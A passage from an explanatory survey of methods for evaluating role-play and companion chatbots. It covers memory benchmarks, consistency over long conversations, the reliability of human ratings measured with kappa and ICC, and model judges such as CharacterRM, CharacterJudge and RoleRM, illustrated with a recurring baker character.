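| No memories | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Mem0 | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| SimpleMem | 72.8% | 33.9% |
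| A-Mem | 73.4% | 34.8% |
| MindMem | 82.6% | 59.0% |
| Exactly the right memories | 96.7% | 50.6% |

MindMem did better on the situated probes than a model given the right memories. It keeps notes on the user, the character and their relationship, and a small model reads these before each reply and suggests what the user may need. The improvement probably comes from these suggestions, since a model can have the right fact and still fail to apply it. Jia and colleagues examined 100 of MindMem's failures and found that the memory had not reached the model in 36 of them. In the other 64, the model had the memory but did not use it properly.

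The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote every reply, so the results compare memory systems and are weak evidence of how other models would do. The prompt for direct questions also differed, telling the model to be an answering assistant and not to role-play, so the 96.7% isn't really the character's score. There is no human baseline either. A friend who hears "I feel low today" might just say "Come over", which is a fine answer but would fail the probe. People might pass 90% of these probes or only 70%, and the model's 50.6% would look worse against 90%.

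### Kinds of memory error

A pass or fail doesn't show what went wrong. MEMROLE, the training method from Li and colleagues, comes with a finer list. To make it, they collected 20,000 outputs from a partly trained version of their model and had GPT-5.5 compare each with a reference based on the original novel. GPT-5.5 then boiled down the faults it had found to twelve categories:

| Group | Errors |
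|---|---|
| Memory | Misjudging whether the moment calls for a memory; missing a relevant one; bringing in an irrelevant one; failing to combine several |
| Character | Wrong motive; wrong voice; wrong attitude to another character; revealing or hiding the wrong things |
| Reasoning | Misreading the scene; planning the wrong kind of reply; planning one reply and giving another; using plot information the character can't have yet |

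In the walnut roll example, Dorota fails to recall the allergy when it matters. If she brings it up when the user asks when the kiosk opens, she recalls an irrelevant memory. A test made only of direct questions can't catch the second error, because every question in it calls for a memory. A language model judged that 62.8% of the 181,137 character turns in the novels Li and colleagues used needed no memory of an earlier scene. Supplying too many memories can also make a model perform worse. Their smaller model improved as the limit rose from none to about five memories per scene, gained little more at ten and got worse at twenty.

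Li and colleagues use this list of errors in training but don't count the errors in their test. In the test, GPT-5.5 gives each whole conversation six grades from 0 to 100, two of which concern memory. *Memory activation quality* is whether the character draws on the right memories, draws on enough of them and uses them fittingly. *Reasoning consistency* is whether the character's behaviour follows from its past. Grok 4.2 scored 70.9 on the first, close to the top score of 73.0, but only 50.0 on the second.

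Each character has its own memory store, which handles the fourth kind of memory. The store contains only earlier scenes in which the character was physically present. If two neighbours plan a surprise party for Dorota while she is at work, that scene never enters her store. The rule is slightly too strict, because people also learn things from letters and gossip.

### Characters who change

If a character's personality changes over a story, a model must reflect that change as well as keep later events out of the character's memory. TimeChara, an earlier benchmark, checks what a character knows at a given point. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how the character would behave at that point. For example, a former bully gets in touch after ten years and asks Harry Potter for help. The Harry of the first book should refuse, a later Harry should hesitate, and the Harry of the fifth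 book should agree.

Song and colleagues used language models to extract 570 character arcs from 19 novels. Each arc traces one change in one character, such as from punishing to forgiving, and divides it into phases. The researchers wrote 4,854 probes, each with one question and a reference answer for every phase. The probes place the character in a scene from the novel, a new scene in its world, or another era.

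A judge model compares each answer with the reference and gives three grades from 1 to 100, for the action, the reasoning, and whether the reference's reasoning would lead to that action. A fourth grade covers the answers for all phases together, because a model might do acceptably in each phase but barely change between phases.

The main results cover five novels whose character arcs human annotators had checked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 52.4 overall when given only the character's name and the chapter, 56.7 when also given relevant passages from the book, and 62.4 when given the character's arc up to that chapter. Compared with the best alternative context, the arc added only 0.5 points on scenes from the novel, where the text describes what happened, but 7.7 points on scenes set in another era.

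Song and colleagues acknowledge that part of this advantage comes from the design, because the same process produced both the arcs and the reference answers. An arc therefore shows the model how the test's makers interpreted the character. But an arc from another character in the same novel did not help two of the three models they tested, including the one that gained most from the correct arc, so the format alone doesn't explain the gain.

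The lesson is less obvious for a companion app. Dorota's story has no chapters, and her profile never changes. But after three months of nightly chats, she should probably be warmer to a regular user than to a stranger, and a benchmark that counts every departure from the profile as an error would lower her score for that warmth.

### Long conversations

Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the models they tested recalled noticeably less once a conversation passed 80 messages. Models can now read far longer texts, but they still struggle with long stories. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 interactive stories based on film synopses. The tested model narrates for up to 100 turns, while another model plays the hero and is deliberately difficult. For example, after the narrator has said that the only key is inside the locked room,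 the hero might insist on having taken it yesterday, and many models accept this.

After every turn, other models check the narration against a running list of established facts and against fixed plot rules, such as that the betrayal must come after the alliance. They also check that the narration doesn't ignore what the player did. A second check guards against false alarms, and the first confirmed conflict ends the story.

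GPT-5.2 did best of six models from 2024 to early 2026, but only 42% of its stories were still free of consistency errors after 20 turns. The most common failure was contradicting established facts, which occurred in 40% to 68% of stories, depending on the model.

These figures don't show that the models get worse as a story goes on. If a model has the same chance *p* of a conflict on every turn, the share of stories that survive *n* turns is

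*S*ₙ = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the chance *p* of a conflict is the same at every turn, a survival rate of 42% after 20 turns gives *p* ≈ 0.042, or about one conflict in 24 turns. At that rate, only about 1% of stories would last 100 turns, even though the model's memory is no worse at turn 90 than at turn 5. To show that memory fades, a benchmark has to report the rate of conflicts at each stage among the stories still running. The cause may not matter much to users, since the story becomes inconsistent either way, but it matters to developers because a steady error rate calls for a model that makes fewer errors overall, while a rising one calls for better storage of the early turns.

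MemReal-Bench reports scores by stage, and they show no clear decline. Between the first 15 sessions and the last 13, the three older memory systems lost 4 to 5 points on the situated probes, while MindMem gained about 7. Each stage has only about 100 probes, so changes of this size could be due to chance.

A difficult player tests a character more harshly than most users would. But users do misremember, and a lonely one may insist on something that never happened. Dorota should disagree if the user says, "You told me there were no nuts in the walnut roll."

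### Easy to grade, but easy to overrate

Memory is easier to rate than engagement because raters can check it against a fact. CharacterBench's trained judge agrees with people more closely on memory than on engagement, as long as it is given that fact.

The advantage also shrinks as the test gets closer to real conversation. Jia and colleagues had ten people rate a sample of 90 MemReal-Bench replies and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.85 for direct answers and 0.61 for situated ones. Deciding whether "How did Thursday go?" draws on what the user said about the interview takes some interpretation, while whether Dorota named Marek is a matter of fact.

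A model can score high on memory and low on human-likeness, or the reverse. Qwen1.5-14B had the best Chinese memory score of the eighteen models in CharacterBench, 4.31, but the fourth-lowest human-likeness score, 2.60. On the MEMROLE test, Doubao-seed-2.0-Pro came first of nineteen models on anthropomorphism but eleventh on memory activation. Llama3-70B did well on both in CharacterBench, with 4.04 on memory and the best human-likeness score in the same table, 3.36.

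CharacterBench's method of scoring memory makes Qwen's result less surprising. Answering a direct question about an earlier line is much like a reading-comprehension exercise, and full answers score higher than brief ones. "Your sister, whom you mentioned earlier, has a walnut allergy" would get top marks for memory but would sound unnatural from a baker at four in the morning. The memory and human-likeness scores also come from different replies, so nobody graded Qwen's 250 memory answers for how natural they sounded. Grading the same replies on both would show whether a model remembers the way a person does or only looks things up.

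## Collecting ratings from people

The meaning of a human rating depends on who gave it, what they read, what scale they used, how many others rated the same thing, and how disagreements were handled. Zhou and colleagues describe most of these choices for CharacterBench, while Tu and colleagues say less about them for CharacterEval. Neither paper reports how often its raters agreed.

### The user or an outside reader

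Outside readers cost less than users because several can grade the same stored conversation, but they have to guess what the user felt. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurate such guesses are. Crowd workers had 314 chats of about ten turns each with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, either sharing an emotional experience or asking about a topic such as the piano, and graded each chat from 1 to 5. For 96 of the chats, three other workers read the transcript and graded it as if they were the user.

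The rank correlations between the users' grades and the readers' average were low:

| Quality | Emotional chats | Topic chats |
|---|---|---|
| How much the user liked the chat | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Consistency | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Similarity of speaking style | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| Empathy (emotional) or engagingness (topic) | 0.27 | 0.14 |

In one chat about a tax return, the system opened with casual phrases like "Ah" and "huh", while the user began more formally and loosened up later. The user rated the match in style 2, and the readers rated it 4, 4 and 5. Numaya and colleagues suspect that the user noticed having to adapt, while the readers saw two speakers who ended up sounding alike.

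Studies outside role-play have also found differences between the ratings of people who took part in a conversation and those of outside readers. In *Substance over Style* (2025), a study of coaching chatbots, three experts graded 155 transcripts, and their grades showed only low to moderate agreement with those of the people being coached. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians found chatbots' written answers to patients more empathetic than physicians' answers, and another in which people who had taken part in conversations found chatbots less empathetic than human partners.

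Outsiders are a reasonable choice for memory, which they can check against the conversation, but a poor substitute for the user on engagement.

### A reply or a whole conversation

Zhou and colleagues had annotators grade single replies, so it is clear what each grade refers to. An annotator who grades a whole conversation has to decide what matters in it. Numaya and colleagues think this is one reason their annotators disagreed, because people who focus on different parts of a 20-message chat will grade it differently.

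But chatbots that score well on single replies don't always get high ratings for whole conversations. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* tested a chatbot called Carebot, which did well when automatic methods scored single replies. Participants who discussed their own situations with it rated it no higher overall and more often found its replies too practical. This comparison can't show whether conversation length made the difference, because the judges also changed from automatic methods to people.

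Another option is to have readers mark specific behaviours turn by turn. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, tried both methods on meetings and debates, some real and some written by GPT-4.1. When five annotators gave each conversation a grade from 1 to 10, the average rank correlation between one annotator and the others was 0.52 for consistency and 0.44 for collaborativeness. When they counted behaviours, agreement depended heavily on the behaviour:

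| Behaviour | Average number found in 1,080 turns | Rank correlation between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 33.4 | 0.73 |
| Going off topic | 11.6 | 0.42 |
| Repetition | 18.4 | 0.37 |
| Logical contradiction | 6.0 | 0.21 |
| Misunderstanding | 4.6 | 0.00 |

Counting works well for visible events such as interruptions. Contradictions are harder to count because they are rare and raters have to remember the earlier statement to notice one. CharacterBench avoids this problem by giving raters the fact to check.

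In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), users graded their own conversations turn by turn. For each reply, they answered at least ten yes-or-no questions twice, once for what the model did and once for what they would have preferred, and wrote the reply they would have liked to receive. The paired answers are useful because they separate, for example, noticing that a character teased you from wanting to be teased. The method is also a lot of work, and the 200 conversations came from only eleven people, all native English speakers living in the United States.

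### The scale

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 200 samples for each dimension and then chose between two and five levels:

| Levels | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| 2 | Morality stability, morality robustness |
| 3 | Boundary consistency, behaviour consistency (human questions) |
| 4 | Memory consistency, fact accuracy, attribute consistency, behaviour consistency (bot questions), both emotion dimensions |
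| 5 | Human-likeness, engagement |

The two dimensions that depend most on the reader's taste have the most rating levels. The extra levels let a rater separate a charming reply from a pleasant one, but they also give two raters more ways to disagree. Tu and colleagues used five levels for all twelve of their human-rated dimensions.

People use the same rating scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the average grade ranged from 2.30 for the harshest rater to 3.65 for the most generous. One rater gave an extreme grade (1 or 5) 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time.

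Differences in how strictly annotators grade can distort CharacterEval's scores, because twelve annotators shared the work and each example received grades on only some dimensions. Suppose a harsh annotator would give model A a 2 and model B a 3, and a generous one would give them a 4 and a 5. Both prefer B, but if the harsh annotator grades only B and the generous one grades only A, A wins by 4 to 3. Having each annotator grade every model's reply to the same message prevents this, but Tu and colleagues don't say whether they did so.

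Training annotators also helps. CharacterBench's annotators each graded 100 practice samples per dimension and received feedback before starting. Inspectors then checked 150 random samples from each batch of their work, and the annotators revised their grades and had them rechecked until at least 95% passed. This pass rate is good evidence that the annotators learned to apply the inspectors' rules, but it doesn't show that people grading independently would agree, because the annotators had already had feedback and a chance to revise.

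### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same grade. Some of that agreement is luck. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all yes-or-no questions. *Cohen's kappa* removes the luck:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their usual mix of answers but gave them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

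In Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, annotators compared 175 pairs of conversations in which an assistant helped a simulated user book a hotel or restaurant. Two annotators per pair chose the assistant that the user would find more satisfying, or answered "About the same". They agreed 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.189. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement, which the paper doesn't report:

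*p*ₑ = (*p*ₒ − *κ*) / (1 − *κ*) = (0.474 − 0.189) / (1 − 0.189) ≈ 0.35

The annotators' answers support this figure. They chose "About the same" in 22% of ratings, and if they split the rest evenly between the two assistants, chance agreement would be 0.22² + 0.39² + 0.39² ≈ 0.35. They agreed on about 83 pairs, compared with about 61 expected by chance.

Leaving out ties raises raw agreement by 18 points to 65.1% and kappa to 0.304. Most of the gain in raw agreement comes from having fewer answers to choose from, since the implied chance agreement also rises, to the 50% expected with two options. Correcting for chance also makes the agreement on Meena's two yes-or-no questions less impressive. Chance agreement is at least 50% when raters say yes equally often, so their raw agreement of 76% and 66% corresponds to kappas of at most 0.52 and 0.32.

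Kappa can also mislead when almost every item gets the same answer. Suppose two raters each mark 2 of 100 replies as immoral, but choose entirely different replies. They agree on 96 replies, and chance agreement is 0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.96, so kappa is about zero. They disagree only on the four replies that one of them marked immoral, which are the kind the test is meant to find. CharacterBench's morality dimensions probably have this problem, since nearly all models score close to the maximum on them.

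Kappa is undefined when both annotators give every item the same answer. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a remembered preference should affect an answer, had two annotators judge whether 400 preferences were still valid. Both said yes every time, so observed and chance agreement were both 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. On another question, with a more even mix of answers, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985. A benchmark should therefore publish raw agreement, kappa and the mix of answers.

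Ordinary kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing as much as ratings of 1 and 5. For graded scales, researchers often use *Krippendorff's alpha*, which can count small differences in rating as smaller disagreements and works with any number of raters. Alpha was below 0.25 for every quality that Numaya and colleagues' readers rated.

### How many raters

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between items, with the remainder coming from the raters. If *r* is the ICC for one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

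*R* = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026), in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, studied practice consultations between doctors and patients. Medical students acted out some of them, and language models generated the others, writing both sides. Two annotators graded each of 12 dialogues, and the ICC was 0.131 for naturalness, which is close to what role-play benchmarks call human-likeness. To reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target, would take

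*k* = 0.8(1 − 0.131) / [0.131(1 − 0.8)] ≈ 26.5

or 27 raters. But this assumes that 0.131 describes a single rater. The paper doesn't say which form of ICC it used, and some forms describe the average of all the raters. If 0.131 is the reliability of two raters averaged, one rater's is only 0.07 and the answer doubles to 54.

The small sample is an even bigger problem. With 12 dialogues and two raters each, the 95% confidence interval for a single-rater ICC of 0.131 runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, and three raters would be enough if the true ICC were 0.6. The ICCs for fluency and coherence were slightly negative (−0.134 and −0.040), so the formula gives no sensible number of raters for them.

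Human raters can agree much more closely. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), Deng, Zhang and colleagues had three trained annotators grade 70 emotionally or ethically difficult dialogues from 1 to 10. They report an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.716 for "specificity and engagement", based on the average of the three raters. That implies a reliability of about 0.46 for one rater, and five raters would reach 0.8. Their form of ICC ignores consistent differences in how harshly raters grade, which makes agreement look better. The dialogues also came from models of very different quality, which makes it easier for raters to agree than if all the models were good.

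A benchmark that only ranks models may not need reliable grades for each reply, since errors also average out across replies. Suppose grades have a standard deviation of one point, one rater's reliability is 0.131, and there is money for 500 grades per model:

| How the 500 grades are spent | Standard error of the model's average |
|---|---|
| 500 replies, 1 rater each | 0.045 |
| 250 replies, 2 raters each | 0.048 |
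| 20 replies, 25 raters each | 0.091 |

CharacterBench's choice of two raters per reply looks sensible, because it loses very little precision and lets the researchers measure agreement. Twenty-five raters per reply would be wasteful for a ranking, but would help if the researchers wanted to score a particular reply precisely.

Averaging the grades of 27 outsiders gives a precise estimate of what outsiders think, which may still differ from what the user thinks. Some of the gap that Numaya and colleagues found between readers' and users' grades is noise. If the readers' alpha was 0.25, the average of three would have a reliability of 0.5, and its correlation with anything else could not be expected to exceed √0.5, or about 0.7. If alpha was 0.05, the limit would be about 0.37, so noise could explain most of the gap. To find out, researchers could have more readers grade the same chats and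 see whether the correlation with the users' grades rises.

### When raters disagree

When two annotators disagree on a grade, CharacterBench brings in a third, and they discuss it until all agree. This works well for memory. If one annotator missed that a speaker had already given her nephew's name, the others can point to the line, and the final grade will be better than an average of a right grade and a wrong one.

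For engagement, raters may disagree because they like different things. Suppose a user tells Dorota that they got the job, and she replies either "About time, kid" or "Good for you, kid. Have a roll on the house." Three raters grade both:

| Reply | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average | Grade after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About time, kid" | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.0 | 4 |
| "Good for you, kid…" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

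The stored grades are identical, but two raters love the dry reply and one finds it cold. A developer would want to know that, because the dry Dorota might have fewer but more devoted users. Discussion can also favour whoever argues best, and a judge model trained on the agreed grades will learn that person's taste. Averaging loses the split too. Keeping every rater's original grade avoids these problems, requires no extra rating, and lets other researchers calculate agreement.

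Raters disagree partly because their tastes differ and partly because some are careless. Researchers can tell these causes apart by having raters score some of the same replies again a week later. A rater who gives "About time, kid" a 2 both times probably dislikes it, while one who gives it a 2 and then a 5 is adding noise to the ratings.

### Grades or comparisons

Raters can also make pairwise comparisons instead of giving grades. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five ways of having crowd workers evaluate chatbots. They found that the best method depended on the kinds of models being compared.

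The main advantage of comparing two replies is that a rater's harshness applies to both and so cancels out. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual raters' rankings correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave grades. The gain is modest, and the raters were judging aesthetics, not conversation. Raters can also disagree when comparing pairs, as in the study by Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, where kappa was 0.189.

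*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), a separate project from Crab despite the shared name, had annotators rank five replies to the same message. They picked the best and the worst first, then compared the remaining three. This is efficient because the first two choices settle seven of the ten possible pairs. Annotators were also told to penalise wordy replies, typically those over about 80 words, so the ranking partly reflects that rule. If Dorota told a good but long story about the night trains, her reply might rank lower because of its length.

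Zhou and colleagues used comparisons to test whether training on CharacterBench's data improved a small model, CharacterGLM-6B. Ten annotators each talked to two characters for 20 turns, choosing the better of two replies at every turn to continue the conversation. The model with preference training won 42.2% of turns against the original, lost 34.3% and tied 23.5%. Zhou and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but with about 400 turns the standard error is about 4.4 points, so the 7.9-point lead is slightly less than two standard errors. Turns within one conversation also aren't independent, which weakens the evidence further. And because both models reply to the same conversation, each often has to build on the other's replies, so the test doesn't measure how well either would sustain a character alone.

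Ties are also hard to handle. Almost a quarter of the turns were ties, and in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* the raters who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. Some pairs are equally good, so forcing raters to choose would remove the ties but make those choices random.

Comparisons also don't show how good either reply is on its own. If one model has Dorota recommend the walnut roll and another has her recommend walnut cake, raters can pick the funnier reply without recording that both could harm the sister. Grading each reply would show that both failed, but raters may give a 4 to two good replies that they could easily tell apart side by side. Raters can do both with little extra effort by choosing the better reply and then marking whether each one is acceptable.

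## Using a model as the judge

CharacterBench's Chinese ranking covers eighteen models that each answered 3,250 test messages, for a total of 58,500 replies. That is more than twice the 22,859 replies that people graded to build the benchmark, and every new model adds 3,250 more. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a judge model for the ranking.

A judge can be a general-purpose model that grades by a written rubric, or a smaller model that researchers have trained on people's grades.

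### A general model with a rubric

In *PHASE-Tree* (2026), a paper on characters whose state changes over long conversations, GPT-4.1 grades each reply from 1 to 5, once for fit with the profile and once for fit with the conversation. The rubric restricts GPT-4.1 to the supplied profile, so a model gets no credit for other facts GPT-4.1 knows about a famous character. A reply neither gains nor loses marks for traits outside the profile. A reply that could have come from anyone gets a 1 for fit with the profile.

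Researchers can set up a model as a judge quickly and change a scoring dimension by editing a paragraph of the prompt. But its grades may agree poorly with people's on dimensions that depend on taste. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge, its human-likeness grades had a correlation with people's of only 0.11 in Chinese and 0.26 in English. GLM-4 did best of the general models in Chinese, with a correlation of 0.21.

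### CharacterRM

Tu and colleagues built CharacterEval's judge, CharacterRM, from Baichuan2-13B, an open Chinese model. They trained it on 6,811 examples and tested it on 4,564, where an example is a character, a context and a reply. They compared it with GPT-4, which saw one, two or three sample gradings before it started. These are the correlations with people's grades, using GPT-4's best result of the three for each row:

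| Dimension | CharacterRM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Persona behaviour | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Expression diversity | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Communication skills | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Fluency | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Coherency | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Knowledge exposure | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Human-likeness | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Persona utterance | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Knowledge hallucination | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Empathy | 0.39 | 0.41 |
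| Knowledge accuracy | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.39 |

CharacterRM's lead over the other judge is largest on persona behaviour and expression diversity. Both metrics depend on the actions that characters describe in brackets, so a judge could probably score them fairly well just by learning to detect whether a reply contains any. The two judges are about level on fluency, coherency and consistency.

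The split between training and test data may flatter CharacterRM. Tu and colleagues divided the data by example, not by conversation or character, and an average conversation supplied about 6.4 examples. If they assigned 60% of the examples to training at random, the chance that a test example has at least one neighbour from its own conversation in the training set is about

1 − 0.4^5.4 ≈ 0.99

So the judge had almost always seen the character's profile and part of the scene before, along with the grades people gave there. It could have learned, for example, that annotators enjoy a particular character's rudeness.

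CharacterBench provides some evidence that a judge can score unfamiliar characters. Half of its test replies involve characters absent from its judge's training data, and the judge's average correlation with human ratings was 0.68 on those replies and 0.67 on the rest. But that judge was trained on 3,314 characters and CharacterRM on at most 77, so memorising characters could have raised CharacterRM's agreement with people more. Splitting CharacterRM's data by character would have tested this without extra work.

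### CharacterJudge

Zhou and colleagues built CharacterBench's judge, CharacterJudge, from Qwen2-7B-Chat and trained it on 19,609 graded replies. They trained separate Chinese and English versions because a single model trained on both languages worked less well. The judge receives the character's profile, the context, the reply and an instruction for the dimension being scored. For sparse dimensions, it also receives the target fact or trait.

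The judge then grades the reply ten times, and the most common grade becomes the score. If Dorota says a repairman fixed the oven and the ten grades are seven 1s, two 2s and a 4, her reply scores 1.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the judge without the target and without the voting. These are some of the Chinese correlations with people's grades:

| Dimension | CharacterJudge | Without target | Without voting | Best general model |
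|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact accuracy | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Memory consistency | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Empathetic responsiveness | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Engagement | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Human-likeness | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Average of all thirteen columns | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Voting helped most on morality stability, where the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.66. It did not help on memory, perhaps because the ten grades rarely differ when the judge only has to check a reply against a fact.

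The target matters far more. Without it, CharacterJudge did worse on memory than GPT-4, which scored 0.54, also without the target. CharacterJudge, the small trained model, seems to be worse than GPT-4 at finding the relevant fact in a conversation but better at grading once someone has pointed it out. Nobody writes down a target in an ordinary chat, so the 0.80 figure applies only to planned questions.

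The trained judge beats general models by the widest margin on human-likeness and engagement, but these are also its weakest dimensions. A correlation of 0.52 means its grades account for about 27% of the variation in people's grades (0.52² ≈ 0.27). With 250 test replies per column, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.42 to 0.61.

The graded replies in the test also came from only seven of the eighteen ranked models. Nobody checked whether CharacterJudge is as accurate on the other eleven, or on models released since, which matters if people keep using the benchmark.

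### How the judge decides the ranking

Tu and colleagues had both CharacterRM and GPT-4 grade the same fifteen models on CharacterEval. These are some of the averages for role-playing attractiveness:

| Model | CharacterRM's score | Rank | GPT-4's score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-NPC | 2.946 | 1 | 3.633 | 11 |
| InternLM-20B | 2.911 | 2 | 3.807 | 4 |
| MiniMax | 2.902 | 3 | 3.777 | 6 |
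| GPT-4 | 2.873 | 6 | 4.108 | 1 |
| XVERSE-13B | 2.830 | 8 | 3.941 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.293 | 15 | 3.230 | 15 |

The two judges' rankings of the fifteen models have a rank correlation of 0.55. GPT-3.5, which both rank last, is the only model they put in the same position.

GPT-4 may score the writing style of general-purpose models more highly. It ranked itself first, moved XVERSE-13B, another company's general-purpose model, from eighth to second, and placed three of the four specialised role-play models eleventh or lower. The first result looks like the self-preference that Tu and colleagues warn about, but self-preference doesn't explain the other two.

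CharacterRM is the better judge, since its scores matched people's more closely on three of the four attractiveness dimensions. But it scores Baichuan-NPC and GPT-4 only 0.073 points apart, and it belongs to Baichuan's own model family. The simplest check would be to rank the models by the annotators' average grades and compare that ranking with both judges' rankings, but Tu and colleagues don't report those averages.

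### Can a judge tell who is speaking?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from CharacterBench's, argue in *PersonaEval* that a judge must be able to recognise a character before it can grade how well a model plays one. Each item has two lines of dialogue. The judge is told who spoke the first line and picks the speaker of the second from four candidates with written profiles, or five in one part of the test. The dialogue comes from English novels, Chinese screenplays and videos in which experts explain a subject to people of different ages. For the novels and screenplays, the wrong candidates are the characters whose profiles most resemble the right one's.

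Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 68.8%, and GPT-4o got 40.9%, where guessing would get about 25%. Twenty people averaged 90.8%.

The gap is probably real, but its size is hard to judge because the people and the models answered different questions. The people had 50 items, all drawn from cases where DeepSeek-R1 gave a wrong answer with high confidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues consider this a conservative choice, but an item that a model gets wrong may be easy for a person. They had also discarded every item on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer more than 50% confidence, so judges would do better on ordinary dialogue. Some items are also faulty. One lists both "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as candidates, and another marks Tywin Lannister as correct although the explanation beside it supports Tyrion.

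In a normal benchmark the transcript labels each speaker, so the judge doesn't have to identify the speakers from their dialogue. The skill still seems relevant, because a judge that can't recognise Ron Weasley by what he says may also miss when Dorota stops sounding like herself.

Specialised training didn't help with this task. Two ByteDance models trained on role-play data did worse than the general models they came from. Taking a majority vote over three or five answers made almost no difference, unlike in CharacterJudge. Models trained to reason at length before answering did best. The newest models in the test date from mid-2025, and scores had risen quickly over earlier generations (GPT-3.5 got 33.4%), so current judges would probably do better.

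### Picking the better reply

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, from December 2025, tests judges on something closer to their job. Each item has a profile, a conversation and two possible replies, and the judge is correct if it prefers the reply that three annotators preferred. Guessing gets 50%. The items fall into seven categories:

| Category | What a good reply does | GPT-5 | CharacterRM | RoleRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
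| Narrative | Opens the story, moves it on or works in the user's ideas | 69% | 59% | 91% |
| Scene transition | Moves smoothly to another time or place | 66% | 67% | 91% |
| Role consistency | Keeps the character's identity, tone and worldview | 66% | 56% | 80% |
| Instruction following | Does what the user asks, or refuses in character | 82% | 72% | 94% |
| Safety | Avoids harmful content without breaking the scene | 60% | 53% | 92% |
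| Multi-turn coherence | Agrees with the earlier conversation | 67% | 65% | 83% |
| Attractiveness | Holds the user's interest | 63% | 56% | 88% |
| Average | | 68% | 61% | 88% |

The percentages imply between 50 and 71 items per category, so each category score has a standard error of about six points. GPT-5's weakness on safety may therefore be partly due to chance. The averages are more reliable because they cover about 430 items.

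This is the closest thing to an outside test of CharacterRM, and 61% is not much better than guessing. Language may explain part of the drop, because CharacterRM was trained on Chinese data and some of the items come from English novels.

RoleRM is the team's own judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that learns from pairs of replies instead of grades. The model gives each reply *y* to a context *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the probability that people prefer *y*₀ to *y*₁ is

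*P*(*y*₀ beats *y*₁) = 1 / (1 + e^−[*r*(*x*, *y*₀) − *r*(*x*, *y*₁)])

If Dorota's poppy seed reply scores 2.0 and the walnut roll reply scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that a person prefers the poppy seed reply is 0.82. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit people's choices. But a single score doesn't show which quality made one reply better.

RoleRM's 88% is about 18 points above the best open-source judge, but the test favours it. The same team wrote the annotation rules for both the training data and the test, and produced the pairs in similar ways. The test also contains only clear cases, because the team kept a pair only if one reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. Of the 1,000 initial pairs, 172 remained after filtering. When a benchmark compares two good models, many of the pairs will be harder to judge than these.

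### Grading replies together

A judge that grades one reply at a time has nothing to compare it with. *CPO*, by Ye, Wang and colleagues, describes several problems with grading this way. Criteria such as "engaging" are vague, small changes to the prompt shift the grades, and a reply that gets 0.8 on one run may get 0.7 or 0.9 on the next. Most replies also score within a narrow range, so small variations are enough to change their ranking.

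Say Dorota's poppy seed reply deserves 0.82 and "Cheesecake, kid" deserves 0.78. If the judge's grades vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the judge ranks the worse reply higher about 39% of the time.

In CPO, the judge reads a group of replies to the same message and scores them together. If the judge is too generous, it is too generous to all of them, so their ranking stays the same. Ye and colleagues tested this on 50 contexts, each with five replies that people had also scored. Grading in groups raised the correlation with human scores by 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for GPT-4o and 15% for Qwen2.5-72B. If those are relative gains, a correlation of 0.40 would become 0.50 for DeepSeek-R1.

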